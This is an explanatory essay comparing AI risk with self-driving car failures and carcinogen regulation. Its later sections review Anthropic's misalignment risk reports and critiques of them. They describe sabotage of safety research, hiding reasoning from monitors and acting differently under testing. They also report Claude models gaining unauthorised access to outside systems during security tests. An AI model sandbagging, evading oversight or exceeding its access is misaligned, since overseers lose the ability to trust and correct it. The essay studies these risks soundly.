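Unlike human drivers, who make separate mistakes, Waymo's cars all depend on the same software and can fail together. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask a remote team to confirm before they go on. That works well when a few lights are out, but that night, according to Slotkin, the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, several of them at the same junctions.

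No car crashed and nobody was hurt. Waymo later reported that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. But the stoppage was still a common-cause failure, because one power cut and one overloaded team stopped many cars at once.

Kalra listed cyberattacks among the new crash risks that self-driving cars could bring, and a faulty software update might do similar damage. Suppose that self-driving cars replaced every human driver in the United States and cut road deaths by 90%, saving about 33,000 lives a year, but that each year there was a 1% chance of a hacker taking over the fleet and killing a million people in an afternoon. (These numbers are invented.) The expected annual toll would be about 3,700 deaths from ordinary crashes plus 10,000 from an attack, still far below the present 36,640. But the country would have replaced a danger that kills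 people in small groups with one that could kill a million at once, and the crash statistics would not show this danger beforehand, because nine decades out of ten would pass without an attack.

Shared software also spreads repairs. After an empty Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio in April 2026, the company updated its whole fleet. A human driver who learns to stay out of floodwater doesn't pass that lesson on to every other driver. In June several cars entered highway sections closed for construction, and Waymo recalled the software on every vehicle and suspended highway driving. The same connection could also spread a fault to every car, so a careful operator would try each update on a few cars first and keep a way to stop the fleet that doesn't rely on the update.

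### Is a lower average death rate enough?

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks a lower death toll is only the starting point. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every American car becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths drop from 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to be outraged, and with good reason.

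In another of Koopman's examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk, while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 American pedestrians died in 2022, so total road deaths would be around 22,500, well below the present total. But people who couldn't afford robotaxis would face a much higher risk when they went out on foot.

Koopman therefore wants self-driving cars to meet a set of minimum standards, where an excellent score on one can't make up for failing another. A self-driving car should be no more dangerous than human drivers on average. It should not shift risk onto an identifiable group, break road rules without good reason or have known defects that nobody has fixed. It should also not add to total deaths by drawing people away from buses and trains, which are safer.

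If a government applied this strictly to the school-zone example, it would reject a change that saves 30,000 lives a year. The people who would die under human drivers matter too, and some of them are also children. Koopman calls the example extreme and agrees that saving lives overall is good. In practice, a government would seldom have to make this choice, because a cluster of near-identical deaths usually indicates a fault that engineers can fix. Waymo also shows no sign so far of shifting risk onto people outside its cars. Its cars have 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 86% fewer with cyclists.

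It is harder to answer Koopman's further point that an average describes past software, vehicles and streets, and that any update or move to a new city can make it out of date. The 3/n rule has the same weakness, since it assumes that the death rate was constant over all n miles and will stay that way. None of Koopman's standards limits how many people a single fault could kill. Such a limit would fit well with them, and a fleet with an excellent average might fail to meet it.

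### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Road deaths are manageable largely because the harm in each crash is bounded. Many AI harms are bounded too. A chatbot that gives one patient bad advice about a drug endangers that patient. But the bound depends on what people use the system for, and people may use the same general-purpose model to draft emails and plan virology experiments. If it helped someone make a pandemic virus, the harm could reach people who had never used a computer.

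AI errors are also less independent than human ones. A colleague may well catch the mistake when one doctor misreads a certain kind of scan, but if a widely used model misreads it, every hospital using that model may make the same mistake on the same day. Criminals can exploit this, because a trick that gets past a model's safeguards once may work again wherever the model is used.

Developers can get good feedback on common, visible harms, as carmakers do, but the first clear feedback on a catastrophic risk might be the catastrophe itself. Even for common harms, developers need to know the number of uses as well as the number of failures. Slotkin complains that federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not miles driven. The data on chatbots are worse, since nobody keeps a full count of the harm they do. Developers also replace their models so often that a good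 record may belong to a system that few people still use.

Consent is incomplete even on the roads, because drivers choose to drive and get the benefit while pedestrians bear some of the risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier set out two opposing views of self-driving cars in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025). In a newspaper article, Slotkin called the cars a public health breakthrough and compared them to a drug that works so well that doctors end the trial early. A writer with a forthcoming book replied that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with so many deaths.

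This reply is statistically weak because, as several of Schneier's readers objected, what matters in a drug trial is whether more people die with the drug than without it. But patients in a trial have agreed to take part, while pedestrians near a robotaxi have not. The pedestrians do at least have a vote. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* describes a poll in which 41% of respondents wanted their city or town to ban self-driving cars and 28% wanted to allow them. A city can get rid of the cars' risks by banning them, but no city or country could protect itself so simply from a pandemic that started elsewhere, or from an AI system that had escaped its developers' control abroad.

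Governments can reverse most decisions about cars. In 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran her over and dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors later wound it down. A developer can similarly withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model after publishing the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone might have kept a copy.

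The comparison therefore works for some AI harms and fails for others:

| AI harm | Does the comparison hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crashes of self-driving cars | Yes | Each crash is limited, and there are enough of them to learn from |
| Bad advice to individual chatbot users | Mostly | Each case is limited, but many go unreported |
| Unfair decisions by a widely used hiring program | Partly | One fault affects many applicants, who may never find out |
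| The same fault in many cars, hospitals or banks | Only for small faults | Operators can make repairs, but the first failure may be very large |
| A pandemic that someone starts with AI help | No | The harm can spread worldwide, and nobody can reverse the deaths |
| Permanent loss of human control over AI | No | Nobody would be able to correct the mistake |

A person can consistently welcome AI in the first row and fear it in the last. The Argument's article is an example. Its author campaigns for self-driving cars but thinks governments should not let companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Others might think the benefits of superintelligence would justify even a risk of catastrophe. Supporting that view requires separate estimates of the benefits and the risk, because the long experience with cars is no guide to disasters that cars could never cause.

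## What does the comparison with carcinogens show?

Carcinogens are the other familiar comparison for AI. Bacon, beer and sunlight can all cause cancer, and most people carry on with all three. By the same reasoning, learning that an AI model can do something dangerous needn't alarm anyone until they know how often harm follows. In one way, this comparison is closer than the one with driving. Crash statistics record past deaths, but cancer agencies often have to judge a chemical knowing that it can kill but not whether it kills anyone at ordinary doses. People who test new AI models are in much the same position.

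### What it means to be in Group 1

The best-known list of carcinogens comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO). Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015) recount its history in *IARC Monographs*. WHO asked for a list of known causes of cancer soon after it set up the agency, and since 1972 IARC has gathered groups of scientists to review the evidence on one "agent" after another. An agent can be a chemical, a virus, a job or a habit. The scientists sort agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer in people:

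- Group 1: carcinogenic to humans
- Group 2A: probably carcinogenic
- Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic
- Group 3: not classifiable on the present evidence

In a briefing note for its governing bodies, IARC (2018) responded to the occasional complaint that it thinks everything causes cancer. It reported that, of 1,003 evaluations, 120 had ended in Group 1, 380 in one of the two parts of Group 2, and 502 in Group 3. Only one agent had been classified as "probably not carcinogenic", but IARC chooses agents that are already suspected of causing cancer, so it evaluates few that are unlikely to cause it.

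Group 1 contains the agents that scientists are sure cause cancer, whether they cause many cases or few. It includes plutonium, tobacco, diesel exhaust, hepatitis viruses and processed meat.

### Bacon and cigarettes

IARC added processed meat to Group 1, its category for agents known to cause cancer in humans, in October 2015, after 22 scientists from ten countries had reviewed more than 800 studies. Headlines equated eating bacon with smoking. IARC had tried to prevent this with its *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat*, which explains that agents in the same group are not equally dangerous.

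The difference shows up in the *relative risk*, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. For colorectal cancer, the relative risk is about 1.18 for every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily (roughly one hot dog). For smoking and lung cancer, it is about 20, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*.

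A relative risk means little without the risk it multiplies. About 5% of people get colorectal cancer in their lifetime, and adding a daily hot dog multiplies that risk by 1.18, to 5.9%. If a thousand people added one for life, about nine more of them would get the disease. If, as a round figure, 1% of people who never smoke get lung cancer, smoking would raise that to 20%, or 190 more cases per thousand.

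Yearly deaths also differ greatly. IARC's *Q&A* cites estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat, more than 200,000 to air pollution, 600,000 to alcohol and about 1 million to tobacco. By these estimates, tobacco causes about 29 times as many cancer deaths as processed meat. The gap would be wider if fewer people ate processed meat. Kurt Straif, then head of the classification programme, said in a question-and-answer session for IARC (2015) that the risk to each person is small but matters for public health because so many people eat processed meat.

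Cancer deaths can also understate a hazard's total harm, because an agency that assesses only cancer can't be expected to count deaths from other diseases. The Harvard page cites a separate estimate of 644,000 deaths a year from diets high in processed meat once heart disease and diabetes are included, nearly 19 times the figure for cancer alone.

WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) says the carcinogen groups still don't measure how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure. It adds that the data behind the 2015 evaluation were not enough to determine whether any amount of processed meat is safe. WHO is now preparing a guideline on how much to eat.

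### How much does the dose matter?

A *dose-response curve* shows how the chance of harm rises with the dose. Researchers mostly measure its upper end, because they give rats and mice very large doses or study workers who once breathed far more of a chemical than anyone does today. Nearly everyone's exposure is at the lower end, where researchers have to assume the curve's shape.

The choice of assumption can matter more than the data. Suppose that a daily dose of 100 units gives cancer to an extra 10% of those exposed, and that a million people take in 1 unit a day. (The numbers are invented.)

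- If risk rises in a straight line from zero, the extra risk at 1 unit is 0.1%, which means 1,000 cancers.
- If it rises with the square of the dose, the extra risk is 0.001%, which means 10 cancers.
- If there is a threshold anywhere above 1 unit, nobody gets cancer.

An experiment on 300 animals can't separate these possibilities at the low dose, since even the straight line predicts less than one extra tumour.

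Regulators have usually assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, which implies that no dose is wholly safe. Some scientists take this literally and think a single molecule could start a cancer in a susceptible person. Others accept the assumption only as a precaution.

Even with a straight line, carcinogens differ enormously in strength. In 1987 Ames, Magaw and Gold, in *Ranking Possible Carcinogenic Hazards*, compared common exposures in a way that took account of both strength and dose. They measured strength by the TD50, the daily dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that halves the share of animals still free of tumours at the end of a standard lifetime. A low TD50 means a potent carcinogen. Their index is

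HERP = 100% × (daily human dose ÷ TD50 in rodents)

where HERP stands for Human Exposure dose/Rodent Potency dose. A litre of average American tap water, for instance, contained 83 micrograms of chloroform, a by-product of chlorination. For a person weighing 70 kilograms that is about 0.0012 milligrams per kilogram, and the TD50 is 90, so the index is about 0.001%.

| Daily exposure | Carcinogen | HERP |
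|---|---|---|
| Average residues of the pesticide DDT in food | DDE | 0.0003% |
| Tap water, 1 litre | Chloroform | 0.001% |
| Water from the worst polluted well in Silicon Valley, 1 litre | Trichloroethylene | 0.004% |
| One peanut butter sandwich | Aflatoxin, a mould toxin | 0.03% |
| One raw mushroom | Hydrazines | 0.1% |
| One beer | Alcohol | 2.8% |
| Average exposure of formaldehyde workers | Formaldehyde | 5.8% |
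| High exposure at work to ethylene dibromide | Ethylene dibromide | 140% |

By these figures, aflatoxin is about three million times as potent as alcohol, but the beer scores about 90 times higher than the sandwich because it contains far more alcohol than the sandwich does aflatoxin. The ranking also made some official priorities look odd. Of 35 wells shut down in the valley as supposed cancer hazards, only two scored as more hazardous than ordinary tap water.

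Ames and colleagues warned against reading the index as a direct estimate of human risk. People may react differently from rodents, and if the true dose-response curve bends or has a threshold, the index could greatly overstate the danger at low doses. Few natural chemicals had been tested. Perera and Boffetta (1988), in *Perspectives on Comparing Risks of Environmental Carcinogens*, thought the method too simplified a basis for public health policy. That is a fair objection to using the index alone, since two neighbouring entries could easily be in the wrong order. It matters less for comparisons like the one between the tap water and the factory, where the scores differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

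### From the Delaney Clause to the Benzene Case

American food law took no account of this. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in humans. A can of diet cola with saccharin scores 0.06% on the 1987 index, about a fiftieth of the beer's score. The clause still applies. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye, because it had caused tumours in male rats, while stating that the way the dye causes those tumours doesn't occur in humans.

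A flat ban is at least easy to apply, and a country can live without one food dye. Benzene is much harder to give up because it is an ingredient of petrol and a raw material for much of the chemical industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, nevertheless used similar reasoning in its policy on carcinogens. Once it had established that a chemical caused cancer, it presumed that no level was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

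In 1978 OSHA applied this policy to benzene and cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Ample evidence showed that high exposures caused leukaemia, but there was very little evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 parts per million of benzene, but they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. OSHA estimated that the rule would lower the exposure of about 35,000 workers and cost $266 million in equipment and about $200 million more in the first year, which comes to about $13,000 per worker.

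The Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), though no single opinion had a majority. The law required OSHA to provide for "safe" workplaces. In the main opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", because few people would call breathing city air or driving a car (the example mentioned earlier) unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find a *significant* risk before it could impose a rule.

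Stevens wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. He also put the burden on the regulator to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Only three justices signed this part of the opinion, whereas four had signed the passage about driving. This part still allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions when the science was uncertain, and did not require it to wait for deaths before acting.

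An industry witness had estimated that, even on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the figure, citing a study in which about 600 workers with heavier exposure had suffered seven more leukaemia deaths than expected over 25 years. Stevens did not rule on who was right. He objected that OSHA had never decided whether two deaths every six years would be significant, because the number made no difference under its policy.

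The witness's figure works out at one death per 90,000 workers per year, or a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for each worker over a 45-year career. That is half of Stevens's one in a thousand and about 500,000 times the risk in the chlorinated water example. The risk implied by industry's own evidence was therefore fairly close to the level at which Stevens thought a reasonable person might act.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented with three colleagues, thought the ruling put the burden of scientific ignorance on the workers the law was meant to protect. Leukaemia can appear from two to more than 20 years after exposure, and hardly anyone had recorded past exposures properly, so good data on low doses would not be available for a long time. Marshall thought the uncertainty was about how many lives the rule would save, and that Congress had allowed OSHA to act without knowing the number.

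Later events gave each side some support. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a 1981 comment in the Ohio State Law Journal, describes the court's ruling that year that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits when it limited a toxic substance. OSHA therefore had less to prove than industry had hoped. In 1987 it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with a numerical estimate that put the risk at the old limit far above one in a thousand. The plurality had been right that a regulator could meet the burden of proof. But for nine years after the first rule, employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much benzene as OSHA had wanted to allow, roughly what Marshall had feared.

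### The dispute over hazard labels

IARC doesn't make rules, but governments use its classifications to make theirs, and a label can affect a product long before anyone has estimated the risk. Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, argue that such labels now do more harm than good. They trace the labels to a belief, common in the 1970s, that chemicals divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Since then, about half of all chemicals tested in rodents at very high doses have produced tumours. So have about 60% of the medicines tested, including some of the most widely used drugs, such as statins, which regulators would have kept off the market if they had relied on those results alone.

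The critics' best-known example is that IARC puts processed meat in the same group as mustard gas, which doesn't tell people whether to avoid a substance completely or just limit their exposure. They also complain that the labels were meant to prompt a fuller assessment but are never removed, and that assessment often stops once a substance is labelled. Companies may then replace a useful chemical with one that is less well tested.

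Pearce and colleagues, more than a hundred scientists, had defended IARC against similar criticism a year earlier. They accept that its groups do not predict how large a risk is, but argue that scientists must establish what can cause cancer before estimating how much it causes. They regard IARC's procedure for identifying carcinogens as balanced. In a 2018 note, IARC makes the same argument and says that a label should lead either to immediate action, as with asbestos, or to a proper risk assessment. The note also mentions coffee, which IARC moved to a lower group in 2016. "Never" was therefore too strong, although most reclassifications are to a higher group.

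Both sides have interests in the dispute. One of Boobis's nine co-authors worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta, and many of the defence's signatories had served on IARC's panels. Chemistry World noted that the critique appeared just after a US House committee had announced a briefing on IARC, whose American funding was in question. IARC blamed the agrochemical industry for most of the attacks on it, which had intensified after it classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

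The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Boobis and colleagues are right that a label is a poor basis for a ban, as saccharin shows. But that is mainly an argument against laws that ban a substance because of its label alone, and IARC doesn't make laws. Boobis and colleagues accept that classification can be useful before a full assessment exists. Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* reports that they also accept that IARC's scheme may have some value for poorly tested chemicals. They don't explain who should decide when a chemical has been tested enough.

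Risk assessment has weaknesses too. Food Packaging Forum's *Hazard based management of chemicals* summarises the objections of the environmental group ChemSec, which argues that the results depend on the data used and that a company can delay a decision for years by asking for more. The straight line and the squared curve above show how much a result can change. IARC's main fault is how it explains its work. In *Risk Assessment and Processed Meats*, Lawrence, a physician at Johns Hopkins, called IARC's science important but said it was poorly communicated. IARC probably made this worse by publishing its hazard findings for decades in a series with "Carcinogenic Risks" in the title.

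### What AI testers can learn from this

Dangerous-capability tests identify hazards in AI, roughly as IARC does for chemicals. Testers check whether a model can, for example, help someone grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. Ziosi and colleagues observe that both American and European guidance rely heavily on such tests for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that to judge how likely harm is, researchers also need to know a system's *propensities*, meaning how inclined it is to use its dangerous capabilities.

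A worrying test result is therefore like a Group 1 classification, and treating it as a forecast of casualties repeats the mistake in the headlines about bacon. Testers may also switch off a model's safeguards to avoid missing an effect, much as toxicologists give rats enormous doses. The result then shows what the model can do in the worst conditions and may have little to do with ordinary use.

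A reassuring test result can easily be misread as proof of safety. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) put half the agents it evaluated in Group 3, meaning the evidence did not settle whether they cause cancer, and classified only one as probably not carcinogenic. Capability tests generally cannot rule out a hazard either, so an AI model that passes them belongs in something like Group 3. A test for one kind of harm also doesn't measure others, just as the cancer figures for processed meat don't include heart disease.

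AI has no good equivalent of the dose-response curve, which would have to show how the number of attacks rises with the quality of a model's help and the number of people who can get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies this step from demonstrated capability to estimated risk as the main gap in the evidence on chemical and biological weapons. Studies of how AI affects real weapons development are rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit what researchers may try. Most tests examine one tool at a time, while an attacker might combine several, so nobody knows whether the results overstate or understate the risk. Researchers also disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up experts or lets novices do things they couldn't do before.

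An index like the one for carcinogens might be quite useful for everyday harms. A mediocre chatbot that 100 million people consult about their health could do more damage than a brilliant model that a few laboratories use, just as beer ranks above aflatoxin in the carcinogen index. But such an index would be misleading for pandemics, because a single user might be enough to cause one.

### How AI differs from a carcinogen

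A carcinogen's potency is fixed. Benzene was as dangerous in 1897, when a report from France first linked it to leukaemia, as it is now. An AI model can become more capable when its developer updates it, a user connects it to new tools, or someone finds a better way to prompt it. A capability test may therefore be out of date within months, whereas IARC can leave a sound evaluation of a carcinogen alone for decades.

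The victims of a carcinogen also fall ill separately. One smoker's lung cancer doesn't give anyone else lung cancer, and the death toll from tobacco changes slowly from year to year, like that of Risk A. (The hepatitis viruses in Group 1 are infectious, but the cancers they cause still develop over many years.) This is why Stevens could discuss benzene in terms of one person's odds. If each of 30,000 workers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, about 30 will die. A pandemic with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring resembles Risk B because it kills either nobody or millions, so odds that are tolerable for one worker can be appalling for a country.

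Finally, a carcinogen has no aims, so a mask that keeps out benzene today will keep it out tomorrow. A criminal with an AI model will look for gaps in safeguards, and a misaligned model, one acting on aims that its developers and users would reject, might do so by itself. Toxicologists also don't have to measure propensities or worry that a chemical will recognise a test. A clean result for an AI model could mean that the model is harmless, that the testers missed something, or that the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

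These differences make the argument over the burden of proof harder to settle for AI. A mistake about benzene could waste money or kill some workers, but OSHA could correct it later. If an AI regulator had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, it might be unable to act against an unprecedented disaster until it was too late. But OSHA's old policy would be unworkable too. Stevens objected that it would let the agency regulate thousands of workplace substances merely on the suspicion that they caused cancer. Applied to AI, the policy would cover practically every general-purpose model, since almost any of them can help somebody do harm.

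## Can a technology be unsafe in principle yet do little harm in practice?

Yes. General-purpose AI models could do a lot of harm, but none has caused harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. Some much older hazards also remain dangerous while doing little harm. Two laboratories still keep smallpox virus, but nobody has died of the disease since 1978, when it killed a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England.

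Sometimes a technology does little harm because the hazard is still weak. A chatbot that loses track of a task after a few minutes can't carry out a long cyberattack, whoever asks it to. That protection ends when someone improves the technology. In other cases few people are exposed, as with the tank of toxic gas in the desert. This changes when a town grows up around the tank or, for AI, when a developer releases a model widely or a thief copies it. Barriers can also prevent harm, as the tiger's cage does, but they wear out, people remove them to save time or money, and a hazard can grow too strong for them.

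A clean record looks the same in all three cases, so to judge how long it will last, an analyst has to work out which protection is responsible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to do this for its own products.

### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began. They asked whether the model might take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by deliberately doing poor work on AI safety research. They judged the risk to be very low, but not completely negligible.

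They supported this rating with three general claims. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex work. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The first two claims are about limits on the model's abilities, and only the third is about its inclinations.

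METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw unpublished evidence and agreed with the rating. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) still raises doubts about the details. METR thought Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that very expensive supporting software might let the model reliably complete hour-long programming tasks. Neither doubt changed METR's conclusion, because it thought serious sabotage would require far more ability.

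The rating then rose gradually. In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low too, but higher than for earlier models. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary of the risk from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, from "low" to "very low". Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from misalignment as low. That assessment covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

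### How the 2026 argument works

Anthropic defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards would fail to prevent. It split misalignment into several types and broke down the risk from each one:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

The main types differ in whether Anthropic has reason to think the misalignment exists and in whether it would show up in many situations or only in particular ones.

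| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and widespread | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some situations | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

The first row gives misbehaviour a high probability because Anthropic had already seen its models misbehave. Anthropic argued that the expected harm was still low because these models were trying too hard to finish their tasks and had no hidden plan.

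The formula is sound, but its inputs are verbal ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. The result therefore depends on how well Anthropic defends each rating, and most of the defences depend on its first claim, that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there isn't much if models lack this ability, but very weak evidence if they have it. Anthropic acknowledges that if its first claim failed, many of the others would too.

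This makes the argument vulnerable to something like a common-cause failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, that it would then lead to 10 million deaths on average, and that safeguards would prevent all but a fifth of them. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths. Now suppose the model is much better at hiding than anyone thought. The true probability might be 1 in 100, and the safeguards might miss four fifths of the harm:

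- As assessed: 0.001 × 10,000,000 × 0.2 = 2,000
- If the model can hide: 0.01 × 10,000,000 × 0.8 = 80,000

One mistaken belief about the model's abilities has made the estimate 40 times too low. An analyst who treated the factors as separate safety margins would miss this.

Anthropic's claims alone would have supported a rating of very low for the types in the table. It chose low as a precaution because it had become less certain, so the change doesn't mean that it caught a model plotting against it. A company that becomes less sure of its evidence as its models improve has good reason to raise the rating, even if nothing has gone wrong.

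### What the critics found

METR's answer in October 2026 was a tentative yes for Anthropic's models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples Anthropic had kept out of the public version.

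The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Still, the reviewers were most reassured by the models' weakness, a protection that Anthropic and its competitors are working hardest to remove.

METR has also examined Anthropic's assessments of a related danger, that AI could automate research and speed up progress beyond what society can manage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 assessment didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, with much better access to private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been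 low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed Anthropic's openness and agreed that "low" was a better label than "very low". But *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's long commentary on the August document, sharply criticizes several of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had listed eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely or manageable. Mowshowitz objected that a company that prepares for eight dangers it has thought of learns little about how it would cope with one it hasn't.

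Anthropic's definition of the threat may also be too narrow, because it concentrated on deliberate harm and left out careless work and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz argued that much of the damage in a recent hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was incidental to what the AI was trying to do. The hack followed failures at OpenAI. This objection is strong if the aim is to estimate all the risk from AI acting by itself, but weaker against Anthropic's narrower claim about misalignment, since a company may reasonably assess mistakes separately as long as it does assess them.

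Mowshowitz also doubted that misalignment confined to particular situations is much less dangerous than the widespread kind, because the situation might be one where the model is confident that nobody is testing it. Severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic did not know about would already have escaped detection, so it is hard to see why safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to stop the harm. "Somewhat likely" is a modest claim, but it applies to the row of the table where the harm could be greatest.

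The most concrete objection is to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three incidents by later searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August 2026. Mowshowitz asked why anyone should trust the company to spot something subtler.

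Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This makes it unlikely that there were many similar, visible break-ins, but it is weaker evidence against behaviour that leaves no obvious trace. A search done months later also can't prevent the incidents it finds.

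Better methods may not be available soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that the science of loss-of-control risk was at an early stage and had no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

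### Why an inability argument expires

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry introduced them formally in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and AI developers have recently borrowed the idea. (Anthropic calls its documents risk reports because they estimate the level of risk without arguing that it meets a limit fixed in advance.)

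The simplest safety case for an AI model is an *inability argument*. The developer picks a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and works out what a model would have to do to cause it or help someone else cause it. Testers then set tasks that should be easier than the real thing and give the model good tools and many attempts. If it still fails by a wide margin, the developer concludes that it can't cause that catastrophe.

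When it works, this argument is very strong because the developer doesn't have to show that users are honest, that the model has good aims or that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. But it covers only the model and tools that the testers tried. Anthropic (2025) found that its pilot assessment of Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1, a closely related model, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The August 2026 report is similarly limited because it describes the position on 15 July, before the company released Opus 5.

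The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen new models quickly gain an ability that earlier ones lacked. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. None of the models it tested up to February 2026 completed the whole attack. Two models from April then did, one in 2 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10.

Multiplying probabilities helps to explain the jump. If all 32 steps have to succeed, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances for the individual steps, or p³² if each step has the same chance p.

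| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A success rate of 2 in 10 corresponds to about 95% reliability per step, and 6 in 10 to about 98%. A model with 90% reliability would fail ten attempts in a row about 70% of the time, and its testers might easily conclude that it was far from succeeding. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can sometimes retry a failed step, but they show why counting completed attacks gives poor warning. Testers can detect improvement earlier if they also record how far each attempt got.

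Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the second April model was better than the first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as the best public stand-in for the kind of long, independent attack that worries AI companies, but not as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. For example, each attempt starts from the same point of entry, whereas a real attacker first has to get in.

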